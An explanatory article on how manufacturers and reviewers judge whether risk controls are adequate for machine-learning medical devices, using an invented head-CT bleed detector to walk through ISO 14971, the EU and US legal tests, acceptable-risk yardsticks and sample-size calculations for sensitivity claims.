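# Judging whether risk controls are adequate for machine-learning medical devices

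## What risk controls are, and what learned behaviour changes

A machine-learning medical device is one in which a model that has learned patterns from data produces some or all of the output. It is often only software. Like any other device, it can harm people, either by giving a wrong answer that a doctor acts on or by failing to raise an alarm when it should. A risk control is a measure that lowers the probability or severity of such harm. Examples include a cover over a live electrical part, a warning in the manual, and a doctor's check of the result.

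Manufacturers must show that each control works and that the remaining risk is acceptable, and reviewers must decide whether the evidence is good enough. For most conventional devices, both can compare the device's behaviour with a written requirement. With a learned model, nobody has written down the right output for every input, so the evidence comes from samples of cases, studies of the device's users and monitoring after release.

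The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports having authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are for radiology, cardiology and neurology. One common kind sorts work for specialists. For example, Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage analyses CT scans of the brain and sends a notification when it detects a suspected aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall) of 3 mm or more. According to the FDA's clearance papers (2026), it runs alongside ordinary care without removing any scan from the reading queue or moving any down, and clinicians still have to view the full images.

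Other software takes measurements. Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity outlines unusually dense areas on head CT scans, which can be fresh blood, and calculates their volume. The FDA (2026) cleared it with the instruction that a physician should review its output together with the original images. A few devices, such as software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in primary care, give a result without a specialist looking at the image.

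### An invented device

In this illustrative example, a hospital network uses a machine-learning model to look for bleeding inside the skull in 20,000 head CT scans a year, one per patient. Five per cent of the patients, 1,000 people, have a bleed. The model's sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, is 92%, so it flags 920 bleeds and misses 80. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it clears, is 90%, so it clears 17,100 of the 19,000 patients without a bleed and raises a false alarm for the other 1,900. Only about a third of its 2,820 flags are for patients who have a bleed.

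A radiologist reads every scan, flagged or not. Working alone, without the software, the same radiologists would miss 40 of the 1,000 bleeds.

These numbers are close to those of products on the market. Hall (2025), in *FDA Clears AI-Powered CT Triage Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, reports a specificity of 88.7% for Scaida BrainCT-ICH, which does much the same job. The study behind BriefCase-Triage found a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 91.6%, but for aneurysms rather than bleeding.

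On its own, the invented model performs worse than the radiologists. Whether the two together do better than radiologists alone depends on how many of the model's 80 misses the radiologists catch and how many of the radiologists' 40 misses the model flags. Neither number can be worked out from the figures above, because the model and the radiologists may miss the same faint bleeds.

### From hazard to residual risk

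Manufacturers of all kinds of medical devices organise risk management around ISO 14971, the International Organization for Standardization's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Harm is injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation arises through a sequence of events and exposes a person to a hazard.

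Diagnostic software fits this vocabulary a little awkwardly, since incorrect information on a screen doesn't injure anyone directly. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, treats incorrect information as a link in a chain of causes. It finds it useful to define a hazard as any outward behaviour or failure of the device that contributes to harm. Under that definition, the main hazard of the head CT software is an unflagged scan with a bleed in it. For example, the model might give a low score to a scan showing a thin layer of blood against the skull. A radiologist near the end of a night shift passes the scan as normal, and the patient goes home. The hazardous situation is that the patient has a bleed nobody has noticed. The harm occurs if the bleed grows and the patient dies or suffers lasting brain damage. If the radiologist had seen the blood, the hazardous situation would not have arisen.

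A false alarm starts a different chain of events, in which a radiologist reads a healthy patient's scan first while another patient waits. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group behind the standard, advises manufacturers to assess each such chain as a separate risk, not just the worst case. Milder harm can be the larger risk if it happens often enough, and the invented device produces 1,900 false alarms a year compared with 80 misses.

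Van Vroonhoven divides the risk management process into six steps: planning, risk assessment, risk control, evaluation of the overall residual risk, a review before the device goes on sale, and the collection of information during production and use. Risk assessment begins with the device's intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a busy hospital might come to treat an unflagged scan as clean and leave it unread for a day. The manufacturer then identifies hazards, estimates the risks and compares them with criteria set in the plan. ISO 14971 requires these criteria to be objective but does not specify acceptable levels of risk.

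If a risk fails the criteria, the manufacturer must control it by choosing measures, putting them in place and verifying them. The manufacturer must then estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains, and check that the measures have not created new risks. For example, a second alert might distract a reader from the first. If the residual risk is still too high and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the device's benefits. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must modify the device, narrow its intended use (for example, by excluding a vulnerable group of patients) or abandon the device.

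### Splitting the probability of harm

The probability of harm, P, is often easier to estimate in two parts. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation leads to harm:

P = P1 × P2

Van Vroonhoven calls the split helpful but not mandatory. Without the software, the radiologists miss 40 bleeds in 20,000 scans, so P1 is 0.2% per scan. The expected number of patients harmed in a year is 20,000 × P1 × P2, or 40 × P2.

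Each probability needs a stated unit. Manufacturers may express it per use, per procedure, per device, per hour or within a population, and the same 40 misses are 0.2% of scans but 4% of bleeds. P1 is therefore twenty times lower per scan than per patient with a bleed, which makes the same device look safer.

The model and the radiologist together determine P1. P2 depends on the size and location of the bleed, whether the patient takes blood thinners, and how soon anyone looks again. A software company may have little data on any of these. Controls can act on either factor, and halving either one halves P. A second reading lowers P1, while telling patients to come back at once if a headache gets worse lowers P2.

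Sometimes no one can estimate the probability of harm. ISO's *Medical devices*, Part 2, a companion to ISO 14971 on machine learning that reached its final draft in August 2025, describes this as expected for some machine-learning risks and advises estimating those risks from the severity of the possible harm alone. This rule is harsh for a missed bleed. The worst outcome is death, so the risk is rated at the top of the severity scale, and a control that makes misses rarer doesn't lower the estimate because frequency is no longer part of it. To show that such a control reduces the risk, a manufacturer needs data on how often the device and its users fail.

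### The order of preference among controls

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer should first look for a design that is safe in itself, then for protective measures in the device or the manufacturing process, and only then turn to information for safety and, where appropriate, training. The 2025 draft keeps this order and gives examples for machine learning.

| Priority | Conventional devices, from van Vroonhoven | Machine learning, from the 2025 draft by ISO | The head CT software (illustrative) |
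|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inherently safe design | Live parts that nobody can touch; surfaces without sharp edges | Choice of algorithm; checks on data quality; test data kept apart from training data; entry fields that accept only realistic values | Training scans from many makes of scanner; automatic rejection of anything but a head CT |
| 2. Protective measures | Covers, barriers, lead aprons, alarms | Human oversight with a means of intervening; alarm signals; measures against loss of connection | A radiologist's reading of every scan |
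| 3. Information and training | Warnings, contraindications, instructions for calibration | On-screen guidance; a plan for handing control to the user; instructions for keeping up users' skills | A list of the kinds of bleed that the model tends to miss |

The controls in the top row achieve less for a learned model than for hardware. Van Vroonhoven describes the first option as eliminating the risk, so that the hazardous situation cannot occur, and a sealed housing comes close to doing that. Better training data make a missed bleed less likely but not impossible. Of the draft's examples in that row, only the entry field that rejects unrealistic values works in the traditional way, by blocking a whole class of inputs. Risk reduction therefore relies more on the controls in the second and third rows, whose effect depends largely on what people do.

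The boundary between those rows can also be unclear. The draft lists human oversight as a protective measure, but if only a sentence in the instructions prompts a radiologist to view an unflagged scan, the manufacturer has supplied information and is relying on the hospital for the rest. BriefCase-Triage has both a statement that clinicians are responsible for viewing the full images and a design that leaves every scan in the ordinary queue. The design is more reliable because it works even if nobody reads the manual.

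### Present is not the same as effective

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that each risk control has been implemented and that it lowers the risk. Van Vroonhoven notes that verification of implementation can form part of design verification, and verification of effectiveness can form part of design validation.

Suppose the head CT software shows a banner, "image quality limited", when a patient has moved during the scan. A tester can confirm within an hour that the banner has been implemented by feeding in twenty blurred scans and checking that it appears. Finding out whether it prevents missed bleeds requires watching radiologists read blurred scans with and without the banner and counting the bleeds they miss. The banner might make them more careful, but they might also stop noticing it after a week.

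The 2025 draft includes several methods that can help check whether risk controls are effective. Tests of the model can verify controls built into it, and synthetic data (artificial patient records or images) can represent hazards that are rare in real data. To check for demographic bias, a tester can submit a patient record twice, changing only the race, age or gender, and compare the diagnoses. A manufacturer that relies on restoring an earlier software version after a bad update can simulate the restoration and check that the earlier version performs as specified. The draft's method for human oversight is usability evaluation, which studies people using the device.

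These methods do not replace one another. A test of the head CT model on stored scans may establish its 92% sensitivity, and with it the value of the developers' work on the training data. The test does not assess the radiologist, who is a separate control and needs a separate study.

Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating what a device's risk would be without a control that is always part of the design. This saves pointless work when the control is an insulating cover, but the advice needs care when the control is a radiologist's reading. The reading varies with workload, experience and trust in the software, so a manufacturer that doesn't separate its effect from the overall risk estimate may never learn how much it contributes.

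### Behaviour that nobody has fully specified

Software for calculating a drug dose might use 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 400 mg. The correct output is 180 mg for an 18 kg child and 400 mg for a 70 kg adult. The formula determines the correct output for every weight before anyone writes the code, so a tester can check any result against it, test closely around 40 kg, where the maximum takes effect, and read the code to see that it follows the formula. An output of 190 mg for the child is clearly a defect.

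No such formula exists for recognising blood on a CT scan. Developers define an image classifier by other means: a set of examples, an objective and a set of test results. The examples are scans x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, where 1 stands for bleeding and 0 for none. The model f turns a scan into a score between 0 and 1, using a large number of adjustable parameters θ. Training searches for parameters that make the average penalty small:

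(1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here L is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. After training, the developers choose an operating threshold, the score above which the device reports a finding, and run the model on scans it has not processed before.

The sum covers only the n training scans, so the objective contains no right answer for the next patient's scan. Many settings of θ can have almost the same low penalty on the training scans but give different outputs for that patient. This is incompletely specified behaviour, meaning behaviour learned from data with no written requirement that gives the right output for every input.

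The requirement to flag every scan with a bleed states the device's purpose, but it does not specify which patterns of pixels count as a bleed. To decide that, the tester needs expert readers, who may disagree. In the BriefCase-Triage study, three senior radiologists supplied the reference answers for 544 cases from six US sites, and the goal was 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. This goal allows for some wrong answers. Unlike a dose of 190 mg, a single missed aneurysm does not show that the device breaks its specification, and a single correct answer gives little assurance about the next case. The evidence is a proportion measured on a sample, so it has sampling error.

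A model can also meet its objective for the wrong reasons. BSI/AAMI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), a guide from the British and American bodies for medical device standards, describes a well-known case. Developers trained an image recognition system to tell wolves from huskies. Many of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the system relied on the snow instead of the differences between the animals. Nothing in the objective ruled that out. Separate test data would expose the problem only if they included wolves on grass or huskies in snow; otherwise, the test results would look excellent. A bleeding detector could go wrong in the same way if most of its positive examples came from one emergency department's scanner.

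This affects the start of the risk process as well as its end, because someone has to think of a hazard before anyone can control it. BSI/AAMI warn that manufacturers may lack experience with similar technology when they try to identify hazards. Nobody can read a model's millions of parameters and list the scans on which it will fail, the way an engineer can read a formula and look for where it fails.

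Incomplete specification and randomness are separate properties. Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity uses a locked algorithm, meaning one whose parameters do not change in use. Such a model can be deterministic, returning the same output each time it receives the same scan, and still be incompletely specified, because no document states what that output should be. A program that assigns patients to the two arms of a trial by a fair electronic coin toss is random but completely specified.

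If the invented model is deterministic, its 92% sensitivity means that it detects 920 of this year's 1,000 bleeds and would miss the same 80 on every repeat. The uncertainty is about which patients will be scanned, not about whether the software's result for a given bleed will change from one run to the next. Running a scan twice therefore adds no protection, and repeating a test on the same scans adds no evidence about new ones.

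### ISO's guidance on machine learning

The companion to ISO 14971 grew out of a 2020 white paper in which BSI and AAMI called for guidance on applying the standard to AI. They published a joint guide in 2023. ISO then put final drafts of its own document to a vote in August 2025 and February 2026, and published it in June 2026 as a technical specification, ISO/TS 24971-2:2026. The document works through the existing clauses of ISO 14971 and adds guidance specific to machine learning. According to its introduction, reproduced in *ISO/TS 24971-2:2026* (2026) by the Italian publisher Certifico, it does not create a new risk management process or add requirements to ISO 14971.

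The text changed before publication, so the 2025 draft shows what was proposed, not necessarily what ISO published. The largest change was to the scope. The 2025 draft listed generative AI among the technologies in the field and excluded nothing. The second draft, ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), excluded devices that use large language models or generative AI, and the published version (ISO, 2026) kept that exclusion.

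The line is hard to draw because generative models are also machine-learning models under the guidance's own definition, as the certification and consulting organisation NSF points out in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). NSF lists hybrids that fall on neither side: classifiers built on large general-purpose models, generative networks that remove noise from images, and language models that may only choose from a fixed list of answers. Manufacturers of such devices will have to decide whether the guidance applies and justify the decision in their files.

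NSF also says the guidance fits devices well when they have a limited range of outputs, correct answers that experts can establish and testable criteria. The head CT software is such a device. Even for these devices, the guidance mainly helps identify hazards, through a 15-row table ranging from poor data to users' excessive trust. NSF finds that the guidance mentions sample size, the reliability of expert labels and thresholds for detecting a decline in performance but does not explain any of them in detail, so manufacturers have to set the numbers themselves.

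## Deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable

Suppose a study finds that radiologists miss 30 bleeds a year with the head CT software and 40 without it. The software helps, but if the company had set a limit of 25, the result would still be a failure. Nobody can judge whether the controls are adequate until someone chooses a criterion.

ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable. Top management must write a policy for setting the acceptability criteria in each device's risk management plan. The policy must take account of the law, relevant standards, the state of the art and known stakeholder concerns. These narrow the choice but do not set a specific limit, so two companies selling almost identical devices could adopt different limits and both comply. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether the limit is defensible as well as whether the device meets it.

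ISO's 2026 draft distinguishes the acceptable level of risk from the score a device must reach in a test. For example, the head CT model might pass a test that requires 90% sensitivity, while radiologists who trust it too much miss more bleeds than before. The draft advises manufacturers to set the test criteria during concept development, so that test results can't influence the criteria. The same reasoning applies to limits on risk, because a team that already knows its product misses 30 bleeds can easily find reasons to set the limit at 32.

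### From a limit on harm to a limit on missed bleeds

In the invented example, one missed bleed in five leads to serious harm, meaning death or lasting brain damage that prompt treatment would have prevented. Unaided care therefore causes 40 × 0.2 = 8 serious harms a year. The manufacturer sets a limit of 5 a year for the same 20,000 scans. The number of missed bleeds it can allow is

5 ÷ 0.2 = 25

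With 1,000 bleeds a year, the model and the radiologists together must find at least 97.5% of them, which means missing no more than 25. Neither would meet that limit alone, since the model misses 80 and the radiologists miss 40.

The one-in-five figure matters as much as the limit of 5. If one missed bleed in four caused serious harm, the manufacturer could allow only 20 missed bleeds. If one in ten did, the manufacturer could allow 50, a limit radiologists would already meet without any software. A manufacturer could relax its limit on missed bleeds without changing its limit on harm by choosing a more optimistic estimate of how often a missed bleed causes serious harm. The plan should also fix that estimate in advance and give its source.

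The limit of 5 is a long-run average. If harms occur independently, a device that exactly meets the limit will still cause 8 or more harms in about 13% of years. The limit also needs to be tied to a number of patients scanned, because a network that scans twice as many similar patients would cause twice as many harms on average at the same risk per patient.

### What each yardstick permits

The table compares an absolute limit with four other ways to define acceptable risk, using illustrative figures for the head CT software.

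| Yardstick | What it permits | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute harm rate (here, 5 serious harms a year) | Leaving out a cheap extra control once the rate is below 5 | A device that cuts serious harms from 8 to 6 |
| No worse than current care (here, 8 a year) | A device that causes 6, or even 8 | A device that causes 9 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Rejecting a control whose cost is out of all proportion to the harm it would prevent | Leaving out a cheap, effective control, even when the rate is already below 5 |
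| Reduced as far as possible | Rejecting a control that would do more harm than good | Rejecting a control because it is expensive |
| Benefit outweighs risk | More missed bleeds than in current care, if the device prevents enough harm in other ways | A device that does more harm than good, even if it does little harm |

An absolute limit is the easiest to test against but the hardest to justify. A manufacturer that sets the limit at 5 serious harms would reject a device that causes 6, leaving patients with care that causes 8. It might still choose 5 to allow for uncertainty in its estimates, or because competing products already meet that limit.

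Comparison with current care avoids this problem, but someone has to decide whose care to use. Suppose half the bleeds arrive by day, when specialists miss 2% of them, and half at night, when general radiologists miss 6%. A device could miss up to 60 in 1,000 and pass if it were compared with the night radiologists, 40 if it were compared with both groups together, and only 20 if it were compared with the specialists. Comparison with a hospital that has no radiologist at night would be even more lenient.

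The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" comes from British workplace safety law, under which an employer may decline a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. For example, a second radiologist could read the 17,180 scans that the software leaves unflagged each year, at €10 a scan. If this found one more bleed a year, it would cost €171,800 and prevent 0.2 serious harms on average, which is €859,000 per harm prevented. A company could argue that this is too much, depending on the monetary value it places on preventing a death or a severe disability.

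A company that must reduce risk as far as possible can't use that argument. It could still reject the second reading if that reading took radiologists away from other patients and so caused more harm than it prevented. Without a limit like this, the duty would never end, because a third or fourth reading might always find another bleed.

Weighing benefit against risk is the most flexible way to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose a device raises the number of missed bleeds from 40 to 45, which raises the number of serious harms from 8 to 9, but prevents 3 other serious harms by getting urgent cases read sooner. Patients as a whole are better off, but some suffer harm they would have avoided under current care.

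### The legal tests in Europe and the United States

EU law combines several of these yardsticks. Annex I of the medical device regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. They must also be compatible with a high level of protection, taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible, which the regulation defines as reduction "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". They must judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable.

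Annex I sets no numerical limit, so the head CT manufacturer may choose 5. Even after reaching 5, it must adopt any further control that would prevent another harm without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. If competing products miss only 15 bleeds under similar conditions, Annex I's reference to the state of the art makes a limit of 25 hard to defend.

*Article 9* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, closely follows the device regulation. It too requires providers of high-risk systems to judge that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable, and to consider controls in the same order. However, the duty to reduce risk through design is worded differently. It applies "in as far as technically feasible", whereas the Commission's 2021 proposal said "as far as possible".

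Article 9 doesn't mention cost, and unlike Annex I it has no sentence that weighs risks against benefits. Read on its own, the phrase about feasibility could require absurd measures, such as making the head CT software flag every scan, which is technically feasible and would eliminate unflagged bleeds but would make the flags useless. Another paragraph of the article provides a basis for avoiding this result, because it calls for "an appropriate balance" when providers implement the requirements. The article also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information.

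Article 9 goes further than Annex I's general requirements in two ways. Providers must consider risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and they must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand. The second requirement is not entirely new for device makers, since another annex of the device regulation already requires their clinical evaluation plans to specify parameters for judging the benefit-risk ratio.

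In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the FDA to weigh a device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. Under FDA regulations, there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. FDA guidance lists factors to consider, such as the severity and frequency of harm, the consequences of false results from diagnostic devices, the available alternatives, patients' views and the uncertainty of the evidence. The basic test includes no general duty to keep reducing risk as far as possible, so a US manufacturer could stop at a point where the EU rules would require another control.

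Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market by a different route, in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the old one and must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The standard is therefore an older product, and a new bleeding detector might match its predecessor's sensitivity and specificity without anyone establishing how many bleeds radiologists miss when they use either one.

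### When the AI Act's duties reach medical devices

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made the change, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) sets out the new dates. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, legislators postponed the date because the necessary standards, guidance and assessment arrangements were not ready.

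A medical device that uses AI counts as high-risk if the device regulation requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess it. Taylor Wessing expects this to cover the vast majority of such devices, and the head CT software would be among them. Cuatrecasas explains that a manufacturer that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a device model on the market before the deadline may keep selling it without meeting the new duties until the design changes significantly. A company that plans to retrain its machine-learning model therefore can't rely on this exemption for long.

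Manufacturers would prefer to deal with one law. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the industry association MedTech Europe, argues that the device regulation is already rigorous and that a second set of duties adds work without raising standards. That argument is reasonable for residual risk, because much of Article 9 of the AI Act repeats Annex I of the device regulation. It is weaker for the duty to set test thresholds in advance, which Annex I's general requirements do not state explicitly.

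The amending law allows the Commission to limit AI Act duties that duplicate those in the device regulation, but until it does so, manufacturers must plan to meet both. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*, published on 16 December 2025, could reduce the overlap further. It would revise the device regulation and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Taylor Wessing, the device rules would then become the main framework, and the AI Act would apply to devices only to a limited extent.

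The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 25 November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that Parliament would vote on it in December. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must still agree on a final text.

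### When nobody can estimate the probability

All the limits above depend on knowing how often harm occurs. When nobody can estimate that, the rule in ISO's 2025 draft is to rate the risk by severity alone. This stops a company from using a conveniently low guess, such as one in a million, to dismiss a fatal outcome. ISO 14971 requires the plan to include criteria for accepting risks when the probability of harm can't be estimated.

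IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, takes a similar approach. A conventional programming fault is systematic, so the same conditions always trigger it. Until someone finds the fault, nobody can say how often those conditions will arise. An explanatory annex therefore advises manufacturers to assume that the software will fail and set the probability of failure to 1. They may still use probabilities for the other events that lead to harm, if they can estimate them.

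This assumption is mainly for deciding how carefully a manufacturer must develop the software. Software whose failure could lead to death or serious injury goes into class C, which has the strictest requirements. Since a 2015 amendment, manufacturers may take account of controls outside the software, including healthcare procedures, when choosing the class.

Applied to the head CT software, the assumption means that the model misses all 1,000 bleeds. If the radiologists read as well as they do without it, they miss 40, and 8 patients suffer serious harm, the same number as in care without any software. This exceeds the limit of 5, and raising the model's sensitivity from 92% to 99% would not change this estimate. Rating the risk by severity alone ignores the radiologists as well as the model's sensitivity, because a missed bleed can kill however many people look at the scan.

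One objection to this way of rating risk is that it gives no credit for controls that only make harm less likely, which are nearly all the controls for a bleeding detector. If a manufacturer rated every risk this way, a good detector and a poor one would receive the same rating, and the manufacturer would have no reason to improve the poor one.

However, the rule applies only when nobody can estimate the probability, and some machine-learning risks can be estimated. An undiscovered programming fault has no known failure rate, but a tester can run a detector on scans from the kinds of patients it is meant for and count its misses. The draft also suggests ways to improve an estimate, including studies of how people use the device and checks that the data represent the expected patients. A manufacturer misuses the rule if it judges ordinary missed bleeds by severity alone when a study could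 estimate how often they happen.

The rule makes more sense for unfamiliar inputs. The manufacturer can't use today's scans to estimate how often the model will fail on a scanner released next year. It can list this as a separate risk and rate it by severity. The criterion for accepting that risk could then specify controls instead of a rate, such as requiring the software to reject scans from untested scanners and a radiologist to read every scan.

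### Whether warnings count

Suppose radiologists using the head CT software miss 28 bleeds a year, and the company adds a warning about the kinds of bleed the model tends to miss. The company wants to claim that the warning reduces the number to 24, just inside the limit. Whether a manufacturer may make such a claim has long been disputed in Europe.

The EU directives then in force required manufacturers to inform users of residual risks. An annex to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 concluded from this that such information could not reduce the risk any further, so manufacturers should not claim any reduction from it. However, the main text of the same standard listed information for safety as a way of controlling risk.

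Current device regulation supports the view that warnings count as a way to reduce risk. Annex I of the EU regulation lists warnings, precautions, contraindications and training as the third option for reducing risk, and a separate sentence requires manufacturers to inform users of any residual risks. The US test also counts information, weighing benefits against risks on the assumption that the device comes with adequate directions and warnings.

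ISO's general guidance on ISO 14971 distinguishes telling users what to do from telling them what risk remains. For example, the statement "The software may miss thin layers of blood against the skull" describes a residual risk but leaves the radiologist to work out what to do about it. The instruction "Check the slices next to the skull at a wider contrast setting, even when there is no flag" is a plausible control because following it could prevent a missed bleed.

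There are good reasons to be sceptical of warnings as risk controls. They cost almost nothing to write, so companies may be tempted to add one instead of redesigning the product. They also move responsibility from the company to a radiologist who may never open the manual. But if companies could never get credit for reducing risk through instructions, they would have little reason to find out which ones work.

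A company should credit a warning with as much risk reduction as the evidence supports. As with the image-quality banner, that evidence has to come from a study comparing how radiologists read with and without the instruction. If the study supports a fall from 28 to 24, the company can count the instruction as a control. Without such a study, it should assume that the number is still 28, which is over the limit.

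### The overall residual risk

A device can pass every individual limit and still pose too much risk overall. For example, the head CT software might cause 4.8 serious harms a year through missed bleeds, 1.5 through delays after false alarms and 0.9 through system outages. If the limits for these are 5, 2 and 1, each risk is acceptable, but the total is 7.2 serious harms a year. The manufacturer needs a separate criterion for the total and must weigh the total against the device's benefits.

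ISO's 2025 draft offers no additional guidance for machine learning on evaluating individual risks, or on evaluating what remains of each one after control. It refers manufacturers to the general guidance on ISO 14971 instead. It does add several points on the overall residual risk:

- The justification should be more rigorous when the uses are complex or the manufacturer has little experience with the device.
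- The manufacturer should document the acceptable range of performance, to support monitoring after release.
- It should evaluate how autonomously the device works, because high autonomy can leave users less aware of what is happening and less able to intervene.
- It should check whether users trust the device too much and whether risks in use involve unwanted bias.
- It should consider how far a novel device changes current medical practice.

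The baseline for comparing a device with current care can change. If most hospitals adopt bleeding detectors, radiologists working without one will no longer be the obvious comparison, and a device that only matches their performance may fall behind the state of the art.

These points help a manufacturer decide what to examine, but none specifies how much risk to accept. The draft says that a high risk from a complicated user interface can sometimes be acceptable because of the additional benefits, but it doesn't say how large those benefits must be. NSF found the same gap in the published specification.

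### Who bears the harm

A device may benefit some people and harm others. A missed bleed harms the patient who has it, while a false alarm can delay care for someone else in the queue. The hospital may save money in either case. A limit on the total number of harms does not account for who suffers them.

It can also hide a change in which patients are at risk. In a variation on the example, 200 of the 1,000 patients with bleeds take blood thinners, and a missed bleed is more dangerous for them. All figures are illustrative.

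| Patients with bleeds | Missed without the software | Missed with the software | Share of missed bleeds causing serious harm | Serious harms without the software | Serious harms with the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 on blood thinners | 8 | 16 | 40% | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 800 others | 32 | 8 | 15% | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 24 | – | 8.0 | 7.6 |

The software cuts missed bleeds from 40 to 24 a year, which is within the limit of 25. At one serious harm for every five missed bleeds, the manufacturer would expect 4.8 harms a year. The true number is 7.6, because that rate came from the bleeds that radiologists miss without the software. With the software, a larger share of the missed bleeds are in patients on blood thinners, and the number of serious harms in that group doubles. The limit of 25 is therefore valid only if the bleeds missed with the software are, on average, no more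 dangerous than those missed without it.

A manufacturer could deal with this by adding a limit for the group, such as no more than 8 missed bleeds a year among patients on blood thinners. The law leaves that decision largely to the company. The European Commission's text of Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups, but it doesn't require a separate limit for any of them. Under ISO's 2025 draft, manufacturers should disclose differences in performance between patient groups and may restrict the intended use because of them.

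Separate limits are harder to test because each division of patients, whether by age, sex, medication, hospital or type of scanner, leaves fewer bleeds in each group from which to estimate a rate. With enough groups, even a good device will probably fail in one of them by chance. It makes sense to choose a few groups before testing, where there is a medical or technical reason to expect more missed bleeds or worse consequences. Patients on blood thinners would qualify because a missed bleed is likely to harm them more.

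Restricting the intended use is simpler, but it deprives the excluded patients of any benefit from the software. If the hospital's systems can identify patients on blood thinners before the software runs, they can keep their scans out of it. Otherwise the restriction is only another instruction to radiologists, and the manufacturer needs evidence that they follow it.

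## How much testing shows that a control works

A limit on missed bleeds is only useful if someone can show that the device meets it. Testers can check a dose calculator against its formula, and a few well-chosen patient weights cover most of the ways it could go wrong.

A tester of the head CT model has to run it on many scans and use the number of errors to estimate how often it will err in future. That estimate can mislead if the sample is too small or unlike the hospital's patients, if the reference diagnoses are wrong, or if the company has already used the same scans to choose the model. All figures for the head CT software are illustrative.

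### How many scans a claim about sensitivity needs

Suppose the company's test plan requires proof that the model's sensitivity is above 88%. This criterion applies to the model alone, unlike the limit of 25 missed bleeds, which applies to the model and the radiologists together. Suppose also that the true sensitivity is 92%, though the company doesn't know that. On 100 scans with bleeds, the model would detect 92 on average, but chance could easily produce any number from 87 to 97. A result of 92 therefore can't rule out a true sensitivity of 88%.

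The company can make two mistakes. It can pass a model whose true sensitivity is only 88%, or fail one whose true sensitivity is 92%. To keep the chance of wrongly passing at 5% and the chance of wrongly failing at 10% (a power of 90%), it needs this many scans with bleeds:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.88 × 0.12) + 1.282 × √(0.92 × 0.08)) ÷ (0.92 − 0.88)]² ≈ 487

The square roots measure how much a single result varies at each sensitivity. The values 1.645 and 1.282 cut off the top 5% and 10% of a normal distribution. With 487 bleeds, the model passes if it detects at least 441, or 90.6%. A measured sensitivity of 89% would fail because a model with a true sensitivity of 88% could too easily score that high by luck.

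Only 5% of the patients have a bleed, so collecting 487 bleeds from consecutive patients takes about 9,740 scans, nearly six months of the network's work. The number rises quickly if the company wants more certainty or if the device's true performance is closer to the criterion.

| Sensitivity the test must exceed | Chance of wrongly passing | Scans with bleeds | Consecutive scans |
|---|---|---|---|
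| 88% | 5% | 487 | 9,740 |
| 88% | 2.5% | 606 | 12,120 |
| 90% | 5% | 1,769 | 35,380 |

All three rows assume a true sensitivity of 92% and a power of 90%. The 2.5% in the middle row matches the convention in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance for companies seeking authorisation. Companies typically report a two-sided 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95% of repeated studies. That leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The agency generally does not accept a main analysis that ignores the uncertainty in the measured value.

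These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Two scans of the same patient usually aren't, because a bleed that is hard to see on Monday may still be hard to see on Tuesday. If each patient contributes m scans and the results within a patient have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of scans is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between each patient's two scans is 0.5, a test on 488 scans from 244 patients gives about as much information as a test on 325 independent scans. A company that ignored this correlation would report too narrow a confidence interval, which is why the FDA recommends statistical methods that account for repeated measurements.

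### Errors too rare to appear in the sample

Sensitivity counts every missed bleed equally, but missing a large, obvious bleed is a more alarming failure than missing a faint one. A reviewer might therefore want evidence that the model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 large bleeds. The model may miss none in the test, in which case the reviewer has to judge how strongly that result supports the claim.

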